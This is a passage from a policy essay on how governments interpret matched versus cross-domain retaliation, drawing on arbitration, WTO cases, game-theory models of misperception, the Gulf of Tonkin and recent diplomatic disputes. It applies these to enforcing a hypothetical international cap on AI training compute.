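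The ban was due to begin on 12 July. On 11 July the two governments signed an arbitration agreement that allowed Pan Am 95 flights each way in the meantime and required the regulator to cancel its orders at once. The deadline may have hurried the French, but legal experts from both sides had been meeting since 1 June, so the threat can't have been the only reason for the agreement.

In December the tribunal decided by two votes to one that Pan Am could change planes in London, provided the service was continuous. It also found, in a unanimous advisory opinion, that the United States had been entitled to respond as it did. The tribunal compared the questions of principle as well as the airlines' losses, and concluded that the American measures were not clearly disproportionate. It called this a "very approximative appreciation". Paul Reuter, the French arbitrator, accepted the answer but thought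 one could still have serious doubts about the measures' proportionality.

The American order was close to a matched response, since each side was blocking the other's flights, and it stated the condition for lifting the restrictions. Even so, the tribunal thought France might understandably have read the order differently from how the Americans meant it. The order could have been simple reciprocity, pressure for a quicker settlement, or an example to other countries, and the tribunal was not sure that the officials responsible had thought through which they intended. The tribunal did not cite French records of how Paris had understood the order, so its account of the French reading is an informed guess. But it suggests that a response can identify the offence and the condition for lifting the penalty and still leave the target unsure what else the other side wants.

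The award does not endorse cross-domain penalties as such, because both sides' measures concerned air services under the same agreement and the tribunal saw no need to decide whether an unrelated response would have been different. Its contribution was to attach conditions to retaliation. The tribunal said that countermeasures should be a "wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness" of the other side, and that a government using them should also be trying to settle the dispute.

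### Retaliation with permission

The World Trade Organization (WTO) offers a clearer example of a penalty with no resemblance to the offence. A member that wins a case there cannot simply retaliate if the loser fails to comply. It has to ask the WTO for permission to suspend its own trade obligations to the loser, and it has to choose them in this order:

1. It should first look in the same sector as the violation.
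2. If that is not practicable or effective, it may turn to another sector under the same agreement.
3. If that is not practicable or effective either, and the circumstances are serious enough, it may suspend obligations under a different agreement.

Ecuador reached the third step in a dispute over the European Union's rules for importing bananas. In November 1999 it asked to suspend obligations worth $450 million, according to the arbitrators' decision in the WTO's *EC – Bananas III (Ecuador)* (2000). Ecuador argued that retaliating against European goods was not practicable or effective at the time. A small economy that taxes imports from a much larger one may raise prices at home without hurting the exporter much. Ecuador therefore asked to retaliate in wholesale services and intellectual property as well.

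On 18 May 2000 the WTO authorised $201.6 million in sanctions, less than half of what Ecuador had requested. The permission covered goods, services and intellectual property, according to European Sources Online's *Ecuador wins on banana sanctions* (2000). European officials would have had trouble mistaking the reason for the sanctions, even though suspending protection for European intellectual property looks nothing like restricting banana imports, because the permission came out of a named case, followed findings that the import rules were unlawful, and set a ceiling on the amount.

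It is harder to say how much Ecuador's permission achieved. In 2001 the EU promised both Ecuador and the United States that it would move to a tariff-only system for bananas. According to the European Commission, the United States had held its own authorisation, for $191.4 million, since April 1999. Nobody can therefore attribute the settlement to Ecuador's threat alone.

Raja (2020), in *EU can seek $4 billion in retaliation in Boeing dispute, says WTO*, reported that WTO arbitrators allowed the EU to impose countermeasures of up to $3,993,212,564 a year on the United States over subsidies to Boeing. The precision of that figure is a little misleading. Spamann, in *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, questions whether the harm from a violation can be sensibly compared with the harm from retaliation. Lawyers also disagree about the purpose of retaliation.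 Most assume it is meant to induce compliance, but *WTO Retaliation Effectiveness and Purposes* (2025) argues that it has several purposes, including reaching a settlement that both sides can accept.

Even an arbitrary limit may be enough to make the intent behind a penalty clear. Both governments in a WTO dispute know the arbitrators' figure, so it can serve as a focal point, as the river did for Schelling's imaginary commanders. A penalty below that ceiling is within the expected limits, and one above it is a deliberate departure. The ceiling is set by a third party, whereas the limit on a matched response comes from the offence itself.

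Nobody could get the same permission for an AI breach, because the WTO authorises retaliation only for violations of its own agreements. The parties to a compute cap could write a comparable rule. For instance, if a developer in one country exceeded the cap in a training run, the other parties might be entitled to impose tariffs up to a fixed sum until inspectors confirmed that the developer had deleted the model. Everyone would know what such a tariff meant before anyone imposed it. But Ecuador could retaliate only after WTO panels had found the European rules unlawful, and an AI treaty would likewise need a body that both sides trusted to decide whether a run had exceeded the cap.

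## The case that a disputed breach makes any response hard to read

Defenders of matching and defenders of cross-domain penalties both assume that State B knows it has broken the limit. Sceptics of both start from a case in which B's laboratories have stayed under the compute cap, but State A wrongly believes otherwise and trains a model at twice the cap in retaliation. B knows of no breach that would explain A's run, so as far as B can tell, A has broken the limit first. A tariff would be just as hard to interpret, because A would be announcing a penalty for a training run that never took place.

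How much this matters depends on why B disputes the breach. If B trained the model secretly and is lying, it will understand A's response. If B admits to the run but thinks it complied because it counts 8-bit operations differently, it will know which run A is punishing but consider the punishment unjust. The sceptics' argument is strongest if the run never happened, or if a company broke the cap without its government's knowledge. A can't easily tell these cases apart, since a guilty government and an innocent one would issue the same denial.

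The political scientist Robert Jervis put errors of this sort at the centre of the study of conflict in a 1976 book on misperception. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) summarise his view that states misjudge each other for psychological reasons and through systematic errors of judgement, which can start a spiral of escalation. But they point out that, despite the book's title, Jervis was mostly concerned with doubts about what an adversary wants. A false accusation over a compute cap starts instead with a mistake about what the adversary did.

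### How one mistaken observation spreads

Game theorists study such mistakes with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Under a compute cap, cooperating would mean staying below it and defecting would mean exceeding it. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but over many rounds both gain if they can keep each other cooperating.

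One way to do this is tit-for-tat, a simple form of matched response. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever it saw the other player do in the previous round. Two tit-for-tat players who always see correctly will cooperate forever and average 3 points each. But suppose they both cooperate in round 1 and A mistakes B's cooperation for defection:

| Round | What A saw B do in the previous round | A's move | B's move | A's points | B's points |
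|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defect (mistaken) | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |

They will alternate like this indefinitely, averaging 2.5 points, even though both follow the rule and see every later move correctly. Each believes it defects only in response to the other.

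A further mistake can end the alternation, for better or worse. If A also misreads B's cooperation in round 2, both players defect from round 3 on. If B instead mistakes A's defection in round 2 for cooperation, both go back to cooperating.

Suppose that each player misreads the other's move with the same small probability in every round, and is as likely to mistake defection for cooperation as the reverse. In the long run the four possible outcomes come up equally often, so each player averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25 points. The average is the same for any error rate above zero. If players misread one move in a hundred, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. But once both are defecting, they will also keep defecting for about 50 rounds before another mistake interrupts the pattern.

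The figure of 2.25 depends on mistakes in both directions. If players sometimes mistake cooperation for defection but never miss a defection, two tit-for-tat players eventually defect in every round and get 1 point each. An intelligence service that worries much more about missing a violation than raising a false alarm would push its government towards this worse result.

### Forgiveness and contrition

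A player can break the cycle by sometimes letting an apparent defection pass. In generous tit-for-tat, a player always answers cooperation with cooperation, and at random intervals answers defection with cooperation too. Deciding how often to forgive is difficult, because if A forgives too readily, B can gain by defecting on purpose.

At these payoffs, A can forgive up to one third of defections without making it worthwhile for B to cheat. If B defects once, it gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If B then cooperates in the next round, it gets 3 points if A forgives and 0 if A retaliates. When A forgives with probability *g*, B loses an average of 3(1 − *g*) points in that round, compared with uninterrupted cooperation. The gain and the loss are equal when *g* is one third.

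Forgiveness at this rate helps a great deal. If both players use it, each averages about 2.98 points when they misread one move in a hundred, and about 2.84 when they misread one in ten. But it also helps an opponent that always defects, which averages 2.33 points against a generous player and 1 against a strict one.

A government would find the rule hard to follow. It would have to leave some apparent breaches unanswered at random, without letting the other side know in advance which ones. The rule also needs many rounds for the averages to matter, and two states might dispute only a few training runs in a decade. Anyone who thinks, as the MIRI researchers do, that one forbidden run could lead to catastrophe will not want to leave a third of apparent breaches unanswered.

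Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player that defects without provocation accepts one round of retaliation without hitting back. This works well when a player defects by accident. If one of B's laboratories accidentally runs past the cap and B knows it, B can stay under the cap while A retaliates once, and both can then return to compliance.

Contrition doesn't repair an error of observation. If A mistakes B's cooperation for defection, A defects and considers itself justified. B knows it did nothing wrong, so it waits for A to be contrite and retaliates in the next round. A had already regarded the matter as settled, so it treats this retaliation as a new offence and retaliates in turn. Neither player apologises, because each believes the other started it. The moves are exactly those in the table.

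### Misperception and misunderstanding

B could excuse A's retaliation if it knew what A thought it had seen. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, use this idea to distinguish three problems:

- **Mistrust** is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or is capable of.
- **Misperception** is imperfect observation of what an adversary does.
- **Misunderstanding** is uncertainty about what an adversary has observed, or about how much it currently trusts you.

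Their account of American and Chinese views of Taiwan illustrates the last of these. Most Americans thought Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island as Speaker of the House was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation. A government that doesn't know how its rival interpreted such an act will struggle to interpret what the rival does next.

In their model, each of two countries is either bad, and always acts aggressively, or normal, and prefers peace if it is fairly confident that the other is normal too. (In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player gains by cheating even a trusted partner in a single round.) The countries take turns to move first, and the second mover sometimes mistakes a peaceful move for an aggressive one, but never the reverse.

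As an illustration of the model, suppose each country initially puts the chance that the other is bad at 10 per cent, and a peaceful move looks aggressive 5 per cent of the time. Peace is worth 1 to a normal country and mutual conflict is worth 0. A normal country loses 1 if it acts peacefully against an aggressor and gains 0.5 if it acts aggressively against a peaceful country. With these payoffs, it will make a peaceful first move only if it puts the chance that the other is bad below about 47 per cent.

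Both countries are in fact normal. B moves first and acts peacefully, but A sees aggression. A initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that B was bad. A bad B would always look aggressive, while a normal B would look aggressive 5 per cent of the time. A therefore now thinks the chance that B is bad is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or about 69 per cent. When it is A's turn to move first, A acts aggressively.

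What happens next depends on whether B knows about A's mistake. If the misperception is public, B knows that even a normal A would now act aggressively, so B learns nothing new about A from the move. B still thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that A is bad, and it makes another peaceful move. A will probably see this one correctly. If it does, it learns that B is normal, because a bad country never acts peacefully, and it stops retaliating. B may need several attempts, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal countries eventually reach peace with probability 1.

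If the misperception is private, B sees an aggressive move from A and doesn't know why. A might be bad, A might have misread B's earlier move, or B might be misreading A now. A normal A would look aggressive because of one of these two misreadings 9.75 per cent of the time. B therefore raises its estimate that A is bad from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent, above the limit of 47 per cent, and acts aggressively on its next turn. A expected that from a bad B, so it learns nothing that would change its mind. The two countries stay in conflict permanently, although both would have preferred peace.

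Acemoglu and Wolitzky think private misperceptions are more realistic, since governments can seldom observe each other's mistakes. They suggest that helping countries recognise these mistakes may be among the most useful things international organisations do. Under a compute cap, A could tell B what it believes it has seen before retaliating, as the law of countermeasures would already require. B might then realise that A had mistaken a data centre serving customers for one training a model. But in the version with public misperceptions, the players know for certain that the misperception was genuine. B would instead have to consider whether A had invented the accusation to justify a training run it already wanted.

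Better intelligence might reduce conflict less than one would expect. In another version of the model, governments remember only the most recent move, and conflict comes in cycles. With the numbers above, the countries would try peace again every third round, because by then a conflict could so easily have started by accident that it is weak evidence about the other side. If misperceptions become rarer, conflicts start less often but last longer, since a government that thinks mistakes are rare will draw a worse conclusion from an aggressive move. As the error rate approaches zero, the share of time spent in conflict falls to zero only if mistrust also falls towards zero.

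Uncertainty can also encourage deliberate breaches. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider an attacker that would attack if it could escape retaliation, and a defender that wants to retaliate only against real attacks. When false alarms are more common, the defender is less sure that an apparent attack was real, and the attacker can exploit its hesitation. With the defender's payoffs used above, raising the rate of false alarms from 5 to 10 per cent raises the probability of an attack from about 2.4 to 4.8 per cent. A policy of excusing disputed breaches would therefore have a drawback, because some of them would be real.

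These models support the sceptics' general claim that one honest mistake can produce a long conflict between parties that are both willing to cooperate. They don't show whether matching is better or worse than a tariff, because players have only one way to defect or act aggressively, which could represent either response. Responses in the models also don't vary in size, so a player can't show restraint by exceeding the cap by 10 per cent instead of 100. And the models treat each mistake as independent of the last, whereas an intelligence service that has misunderstood how a data centre works will probably misread it again.

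### The Gulf of Tonkin reprisal

Schelling's best example of a fitting reprisal turned out to involve misperception. On 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. According to Ellsberg's memoir *Secrets*, every torpedo missed and the only damage came from a single bullet. President Lyndon Johnson did not retaliate, but he added a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, and told both ships to continue the patrol.

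Nobody seriously doubts that this attack happened (U.S. Naval Institute, *Truth About Tonkin*, 2008), but the two sides would have disagreed about what started it. The *Maddox* was collecting intelligence along the coast while South Vietnamese commandos carried out raids there under an American plan. According to Historians Against the War, an advocacy group, the commandos' boats shelled two North Vietnamese islands on 30 July. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency (NSA), attributed the clash to such raids and to the *Maddox*'s presence nearby. North Vietnam could have seen its attack as a reprisal, while Washington saw an unprovoked attack in international waters.

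On the night of 4 August the destroyers reported a second attack. About twelve hours later, according to *Arms and Influence*, 64 aircraft from two American carriers struck naval installations in five North Vietnamese ports. They reportedly destroyed or badly damaged about half of the 50 torpedo boats there and set fire to a fuel depot. During the raid, Johnson said on television that the American response would be "limited and fitting" and that "we seek no wider war".

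Schelling called the raid "an expressive bit of repartee" and thought its targets and timing were more precise than the president's speech. The Americans had hit the kind of boats that attacked their ships, and within hours, so in his view no one could suppose that the United States just happened to have an attack on those ports planned for that day. He argued that waiting a week or striking airfields instead would have weakened the connection. If the aircraft had come back day after day, nobody could have told where the reprisal ended and ordinary military opportunism began.

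The Americans used aircraft against ports and did far more damage than they had suffered, so the raid was not strictly a matched response. But it resembled the offence closely enough to impress Schelling. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, Ellsberg (1970) remarked on Schelling's unusual enthusiasm.

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling cautioned that Hanoi might have found the episode harder to follow than two US Senate committees did soon afterwards. He seems to have been thinking of the confusion that surrounds any military action, and his account treats both attacks as real.

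The second attack almost certainly never happened. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a classified 2001 article by Hanyok that the NSA later released, drew on 122 intelligence reports based on intercepted signals, while the official version had relied on fifteen. Hanyok found that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night salvaging two of the boats damaged on 2 August and did not know exactly where the destroyers were. The administration's main proof was a translation that combined two unrelated North Vietnamese messages. NSA staff had left nearly 90 per cent of the relevant intercepts out of their reports. Hanyok thought they were trying to support the Navy's account, but he found no manufactured evidence.

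There were reasons to doubt the attack from the start. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot flying overhead, saw no boats, and within hours the patrol's commander, Captain John Herrick, told his superiors that he doubted many aspects of the attack. But *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2b*, part of the Defense Department's internal history of the war, states that confirming evidence arrived before the raid. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary in 1964, still found the evidence for an attack convincing when he wrote his memoirs.

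*A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (Hanyok, 2006) recounts that Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy, wrote a rebuttal of some of Hanyok's claims. But that rebuttal, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (NSA, 2005), accepted that Hanyok had strengthened the case that no attack took place on 4 August.

### What Hanoi could have inferred

North Vietnam's leaders knew, or could quickly find out, that their boats had attacked on 2 August but not on 4 August. They could have taken the American bombing raid for a late response to the first attack, although Johnson had let that attack pass and was now announcing a reply to the alleged second one. They could also have concluded that the Americans had made an honest mistake, or had invented an attack as an excuse to bomb them. The last explanation must have seemed quite plausible, since commandos had been raiding their coast under an American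 plan.

Some evidence of their reaction comes from 13 August, when the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, met the Canadian diplomat Blair Seaborn, who was carrying messages for Washington. *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 1* records that he angrily denied any provocation. He said that the United States had decided to carry the war to the North to escape its impasse in the South, and that he expected more attacks. He would have had reason to say this to Washington's messenger whatever he believed, so it is weak evidence that the signal failed. But nothing in his reported answer suggests that he saw the raid as a limited punishment for a particular act.

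The Americans also struggled to explain an attack that had not taken place. According to *Seaborn Second Mission*, a Canadian government account, they gave Seaborn a message saying that about the only reasonable explanation was that North Vietnam wanted to provoke the United States or make it look like a paper tiger. Stevenson (1964), in *UN Ambassador Adlai Stevenson on the Gulf of Tonkin Incident*, argued on 6 August that the attacks made no sense on their own and had to be part of a larger pattern. The second attack was strange enough that officials could have asked whether it was real, but Stevenson treated its strangeness as evidence of a wider plan.

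His speech also blurred the limit that Schelling admired. If the offence was a campaign to spread revolution across South-East Asia, sinking torpedo boats would hardly end the dispute. Officials in Washington had not agreed on a limit either. Walt Rostow of the State Department asked in his *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Council* whether the United States should use the incidents to force Hanoi to end its aggression altogether. Pham Van Dong's prediction of more attacks proved correct when the Americans began sustained bombing of the North in early 1965. Even if he had read the raid perfectly as "limited and fitting", that reading would have misled him about what came next.

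### Whether a matched mistake does less damage

Defenders of matching can reply that this objection applies to every response, so it gives no reason to prefer a tariff. They can add that a mistaken matched response at least keeps the dispute confined to the cap. If A wrongly believes that B trained a model at twice the cap and does the same, B may answer with a run of its own, but inspectors could still settle the whole dispute by establishing what happened in B's data centre.

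A mistaken tariff is more likely to start a second dispute. B would see an unprovoked attack on its carmakers and might put a tariff on A's farm products. Each country would then have an industry that benefits from protection and wants to keep it. The trade war could continue even after inspectors cleared up the facts about the training run.

The Gulf of Tonkin only partly supports this reply. The reprisal raid hit only one set of naval targets, but the mistaken report of a second attack also helped persuade Congress to pass the resolution that gave Johnson broad authority to wage the war.

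The reply has a further weakness when the agreement is a compute cap. If B was innocent, A's matched training run is the only real breach of the cap, and A may not want to give up the model when the mistake comes to light. If A had imposed a tariff instead, the cap would still be intact and A could refund the money. The argument for bounded mistakes works better when the matched act is easy to reverse. For example, if A withheld data about its chips because it wrongly believed B was doing the same, it could hand the data over as soon as it learned the truth.

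## How rivals read matched responses in arms control and diplomacy

If Schelling was right, a government that receives a matched response should recognise which offence prompted it and keep any reply within the same bounds. The retaliating government usually also hopes that the offender will go back to complying. A few disputes between the United States and its two main rivals since 2016 allow us to check whether either happens. Most of the evidence is what governments said in public and did next.

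### Consulates and diplomats

On 21 July 2020 the United States gave China 72 hours to close its consulate in Houston. The State Department said the closure would protect American intellectual property and Americans' private information, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called the consulate a hub of spying. China denied the charge and called the order an unprecedented escalation. On 24 July it gave the United States 72 hours to leave its consulate in Chengdu, in south-western China.

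China could have picked a bigger or a smaller target. The United States had five consulates on the Chinese mainland and a much larger one in Hong Kong, whose closure would have hurt far more. Closing the one in Wuhan would have hurt less, because the Americans had already evacuated most of its staff during the Covid outbreak. China chose Chengdu, which ranked between the two and mattered to Washington because its staff covered Tibet. Like the United States, China ordered one consulate closed and gave the same amount of notice, and its foreign ministry called the closure a legitimate and necessary response.

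American officials saw the connection but rejected the justification. A White House spokesman urged China to stop its "malign actions" instead of engaging in "tit-for-tat retaliation". Neither government closed any more of the other's consulates. The wider dispute continued, often with matched measures. In August the United States sanctioned 11 officials over Hong Kong, and China sanctioned 11 Americans. Matching had limited the size of the exchange but had not reversed it, and five years later neither consulate had reopened.

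The two governments also disagreed about whether the breach was the alleged spying, as Washington held, or the order to close China's Houston consulate, as Beijing held. China's response matched the order, which the United States had announced publicly, so nobody had to agree about the spying to understand why China ordered the US consulate in Chengdu to close.

Russia and the United States had a similar exchange in March 2018, after a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The United States blamed Russia, expelled 60 Russian officials and closed the Russian consulate in Seattle. Russia denied involvement. It expelled 60 Americans and closed the American consulate in St Petersburg, and that round of expulsions ended there.

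Matched responses work unusually well in diplomacy. Consulates and diplomats are easy to count, expulsions are public, and a host government can order them without anyone's permission. The government also gains little from a matched expulsion beyond the signal it sends, unlike a state that responds with an AI training run.

### A partial breach over Kaliningrad

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military sites. In 2014 Russia began limiting flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. The territory is only about 200 kilometres across, so an aircraft could still cross it twice and photograph much of it. The United States called the limit a violation. Russia said it was lawful, and that an earlier Polish flight had zigzagged over the area and disrupted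 civil aviation. The limit was at most a partial breach, since Russia still allowed flights there and elsewhere.

From January 2018 the United States limited the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and stopped letting Russian crews stay overnight at some American airfields. These measures were small, as was Russia's offence, which was to limit flights over Kaliningrad. The United States said it would lift them if Russia dropped that limit. Hawaii was a natural counterpart because, like Kaliningrad, it is cut off from the rest of the country and home to a major fleet.

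Russia replied in kind, ending overnight stops by American crews at some of its airfields. It kept the Kaliningrad limit, although in February 2020 it reportedly let a joint flight by the United States and Baltic allies run slightly past 500 kilometres. Three months later the Trump administration announced it would leave the treaty, citing Kaliningrad among several complaints. The United States left in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021.

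For two years both sides kept the exchange small, much as Schelling would have expected. The American measures still failed to restore compliance, probably because they were too mild. Shorter flights over Hawaii did Russia little harm, while its generals presumably valued whatever privacy they had gained in Kaliningrad. The measures resembled the $8 billion tariff in the opening case, which was too small to make State B comply. A response that exactly matches a small breach may often be too weak to restore compliance.

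The possible concession of February 2020 makes it harder to judge whether the matched measures worked. If Russia was starting to relax the limit, they may have been working slowly when Washington gave up on the treaty. It is just as possible that Russia was trying to keep the United States from leaving, which by then was a much bigger threat than anything that had happened over Hawaii.

### A disputed breach and a mirror response

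The dispute over the 9M729 missile gave Russia much more room for denial. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing one. Russia first said it didn't know which missile the Americans meant. Later it acknowledged the 9M729 but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres, and it accused the United States of violating the treaty too, including with missile-defence launchers in Romania that it said could fire cruise missiles.

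In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said he thought Russia had concealed the breach by splitting up its tests. It had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land, and over short distances from a mobile one. Each test might look lawful, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. A state could similarly split up the work on an AI model so that no single run exceeded the cap.

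The first substantial American response combined a matching step with a penalty in another domain. In December 2017 the United States began research on a ground-launched missile of its own, which the treaty permitted as long as the missile wasn't tested. It also put trade restrictions on two Russian companies that it linked to the 9M729. The State Department said the research would end if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia continued to deny that it had violated the treaty.

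On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it was suspending its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and would leave it in six months. President Vladimir Putin said the next day that Russia would give a "mirror" response and suspend the treaty too. He added that Russia would not deploy missiles of the kind the treaty banned in any region until American ones appeared there. In form this was nearly an ideal matched response, because Putin named the act he was answering, copied it and said where Russia would stop.

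But Russia's response matched the American suspension, not the breach that the Americans alleged. If they were right about the 9M729, Russia had already deployed forbidden missiles, and its promise to hold back was false from the start. For that reason, NATO rejected Russia's later offer of a moratorium. If Russia was right, the United States had abandoned a treaty over a missile that complied with it. Each side could tell what the other was responding to, but had reason to consider the other's stated limit worthless.

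The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Later that month the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer felt bound by its promise of restraint, citing American deployments. The sceptics' argument about disputed breaches only partly fits this case, because Russia knew what it had built and, if it was lying, preferred the missile to the treaty.

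### Withholding what the other side withholds

In 2023 the United States tried a more careful kind of matching. Russia had suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but had promised to stay under its ceilings. Washington considered the suspension invalid and responded duty by duty:

| Duty under the treaty | What the United States did in 2023 |
|---|---|
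| Exchange data on missiles, bombers and warheads every six months | Withheld its own data |
| Give notice when missiles and launchers move or change status | Withheld most such notices from 1 June |
| Admit inspectors | Revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew |
| Share flight data from missile tests | Withheld its own flight data |

The State Department called these lawful countermeasures, told Russia about them in advance and said it would reverse them if Russia complied. The United States kept announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. It also stayed under the ceilings on weapons, which probably did more than any statement to show the limits of its response. Under a compute cap, State A could do the same by withholding its reports on training runs while keeping the runs below the cap.

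Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that Russia would not lift the suspension whatever countermeasures the United States took, and that the Americans would first have to give up their hostile policy towards Russia. He seems to have understood the countermeasures well enough. But Russia had suspended the treaty largely because of Western support for Ukraine, so its breach was something like a cross-domain penalty, and when the United States withheld missile data in return, it did nothing to settle the dispute over Ukraine. Inspections and data exchanges had not resumed when New START expired in February 2026.

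Withholding data is easy to reverse, which the law of countermeasures favors, but it leaves both sides knowing less. Every month without notices made it harder for each government to check that the other was still keeping to the ceilings. If A and B responded to missing AI reports by withholding their own, they would lose the evidence they needed to resolve the next dispute.

### A cross-domain penalty and an argument about parity

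The American response to Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election did not much resemble the offence. On 29 December 2016 President Barack Obama expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian country compounds and sanctioned two intelligence services, four of their officers and three companies. The administration explained the measures at length, but said they were also partly a response to Russia's harassment of American diplomats in Moscow, so even the official explanation tied one set of penalties to two offences.

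Russia denied the interference. Its foreign ministry proposed expelling 35 Americans in return, but Putin declined and said he would wait to see what the incoming president, Donald Trump, did. Michael Flynn, Trump's choice for national security adviser, had called the Russian ambassador and urged Moscow to keep any response reciprocal to avoid escalation. He evidently expected Washington to read an equal number of expulsions as a limit. Putin had a good reason to wait for a friendlier president, so his restraint is weak evidence of how he interpreted the penalty.

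Russia gave its delayed answer in July 2017, after Congress had passed a new sanctions law. Russia told the United States to cut its diplomatic and technical staff to 455, the number Russia said it had in America, and seized two American properties. At the end of August the United States closed the Russian consulate in San Francisco and two smaller offices "in the spirit of parity", and noted that each country now had three consulates.

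Both governments appealed to equality but counted different things. Putin then pointed out that Russia's 455 included about 155 people who worked at the United Nations in New York, and said true parity would mean an even smaller American staff. Equality can work as a focal point only if both sides agree on what to count. The same problem could arise over a compute cap if A counted training runs and B counted operations.

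The penalty of December 2016 does not seem to have restored compliance either. American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia also tried to influence the 2020 election. The penalty differed from the matched responses mainly in the length and scope of the exchange, which ran for eight months and extended to staff numbers, buildings and consulates. The matched exchanges of 2018 and 2020 each ended within a week. But election interference was more serious than a dispute over a consulate, and Trump's arrival disrupted the usual sequence of moves, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of matching.

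### Whether people can match what they feel

Governments can count consulates, but other injuries are harder to measure. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) tested what happens when people try to match a quantity by feel, using six pairs of volunteers. A machine pressed lightly on one person's finger, with a force of 0.25 newtons, and the two then took turns pressing on each other's fingers. The experimenters told each person to use the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

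The force rose in every pair, though nobody was trying to win. It grew by an average of 38 per cent a turn, which would multiply the starting force about thirteen times over eight turns. In a follow-up, 12 other people each tried to match a force both by pressing with a finger and by using a joystick. They again pressed too hard with the finger but came much closer with the joystick. Shergill and colleagues concluded that the brain discounts the sensations a person's own movements produce, so a force feels about half as strong to the person generating it.

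Six pairs is a small sample, though the effect was large and consistent. The 38 per cent figure should not be applied to governments, because it describes force applied with the fingertips. The joystick result is more useful here. People matched well once they could act through an instrument that bypassed the bias, and counting consulates or FLOP does the same for governments. Where a government has no such count and must estimate the harm it does, as it might with damage to prestige, it could overshoot in good faith and see the other side's answer as an escalation.

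Even an exactly equal response may not look equal. *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* (2008), by University of Chicago psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues, showed this with a game in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. In one version, according to Scientific American, the first player starts with $100 and gives some of it away. In the other, the partner starts with the $100 and the first player takes some. Whether the first player gives $50 or takes $50, each player ends up with $50.

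Across five experiments, people repaid giving in roughly equal measure but responded to taking more selfishly than the amounts alone would justify. Keysar told Scientific American that people thought someone who gave them $50 was more generous than someone who took only $30 and left them with $70. Taking also tended to escalate when the exchange continued, a result he stressed in Medical Xpress' *The more you take the more you lose* (2008).

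If governments react in the same way, a rival can misread a matched response even when both sides count accurately. A may intend its second forbidden training run as equal repayment, while B's officials see it as taking an advantage and feel entitled to more than equality in return. The experiments are only suggestive, because their players had no advisers, weapons or history with each other, and the stakes were small or imaginary. In the consulate exchanges, each side took something from the other and both then stopped, which suggests that officials can sometimes keep to an equal count even when they resent it.

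### Whether the kind of attack matters

Another group of experiments tests whether people respond to an attack's effects or to the means used. Slides by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, published by the research company NSI (2018), describe a survey of Americans about a hypothetical attack on a US power plant. Its nine scenarios combined three means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout). Schneider compared support for retaliatory air strikes across the scenarios.

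She and Sarah Kreps published what appears to be the same experiment in 2019. They found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber attack than after other kinds of attack they thought equally serious, according to *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* (2022), a book chapter on cyber operations in crises. This supports part of Schelling's argument, because people evidently judge acts by category as well as by damage. A response in a new category could therefore seem to cross a threshold even if it did no more harm than the original act.

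Other results make the type of attack, cyber or physical, look less important. In *Responding to uncertainty* (2023), Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin varied an attack's means and effects, how certain the victim was about the attacker, and how quickly the victim discovered the attack. Covertness had the largest effect on public support for retaliation. Support was high whatever the scale of the damage, but late discovery and doubt about the culprit reduced it. Covertness reduced support just as much when the attack was physical, so people may be more forgiving of cyber attacks partly because these are usually hard to trace.

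The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) reported that Americans in a study by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave chose harsher retaliation for cyber attacks as the harm increased, especially when many people died. They responded about as harshly to billions of dollars in economic damage as to several deaths. The reason given for the attack mattered less than the fact that it had happened.

That last finding should worry defenders of cross-domain penalties, who rely on explanations. If B's public cares little why A has hurt B, announcing the reason for a tariff may not calm anyone. The finding should also worry defenders of matching, because resemblance is only another way of giving a reason. However, a hostile cyber attack is not quite comparable to a penalty that A says it will lift on stated terms, and ordinary citizens may not interpret such an act as a foreign ministry would.

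### Answering an act that the other side denies

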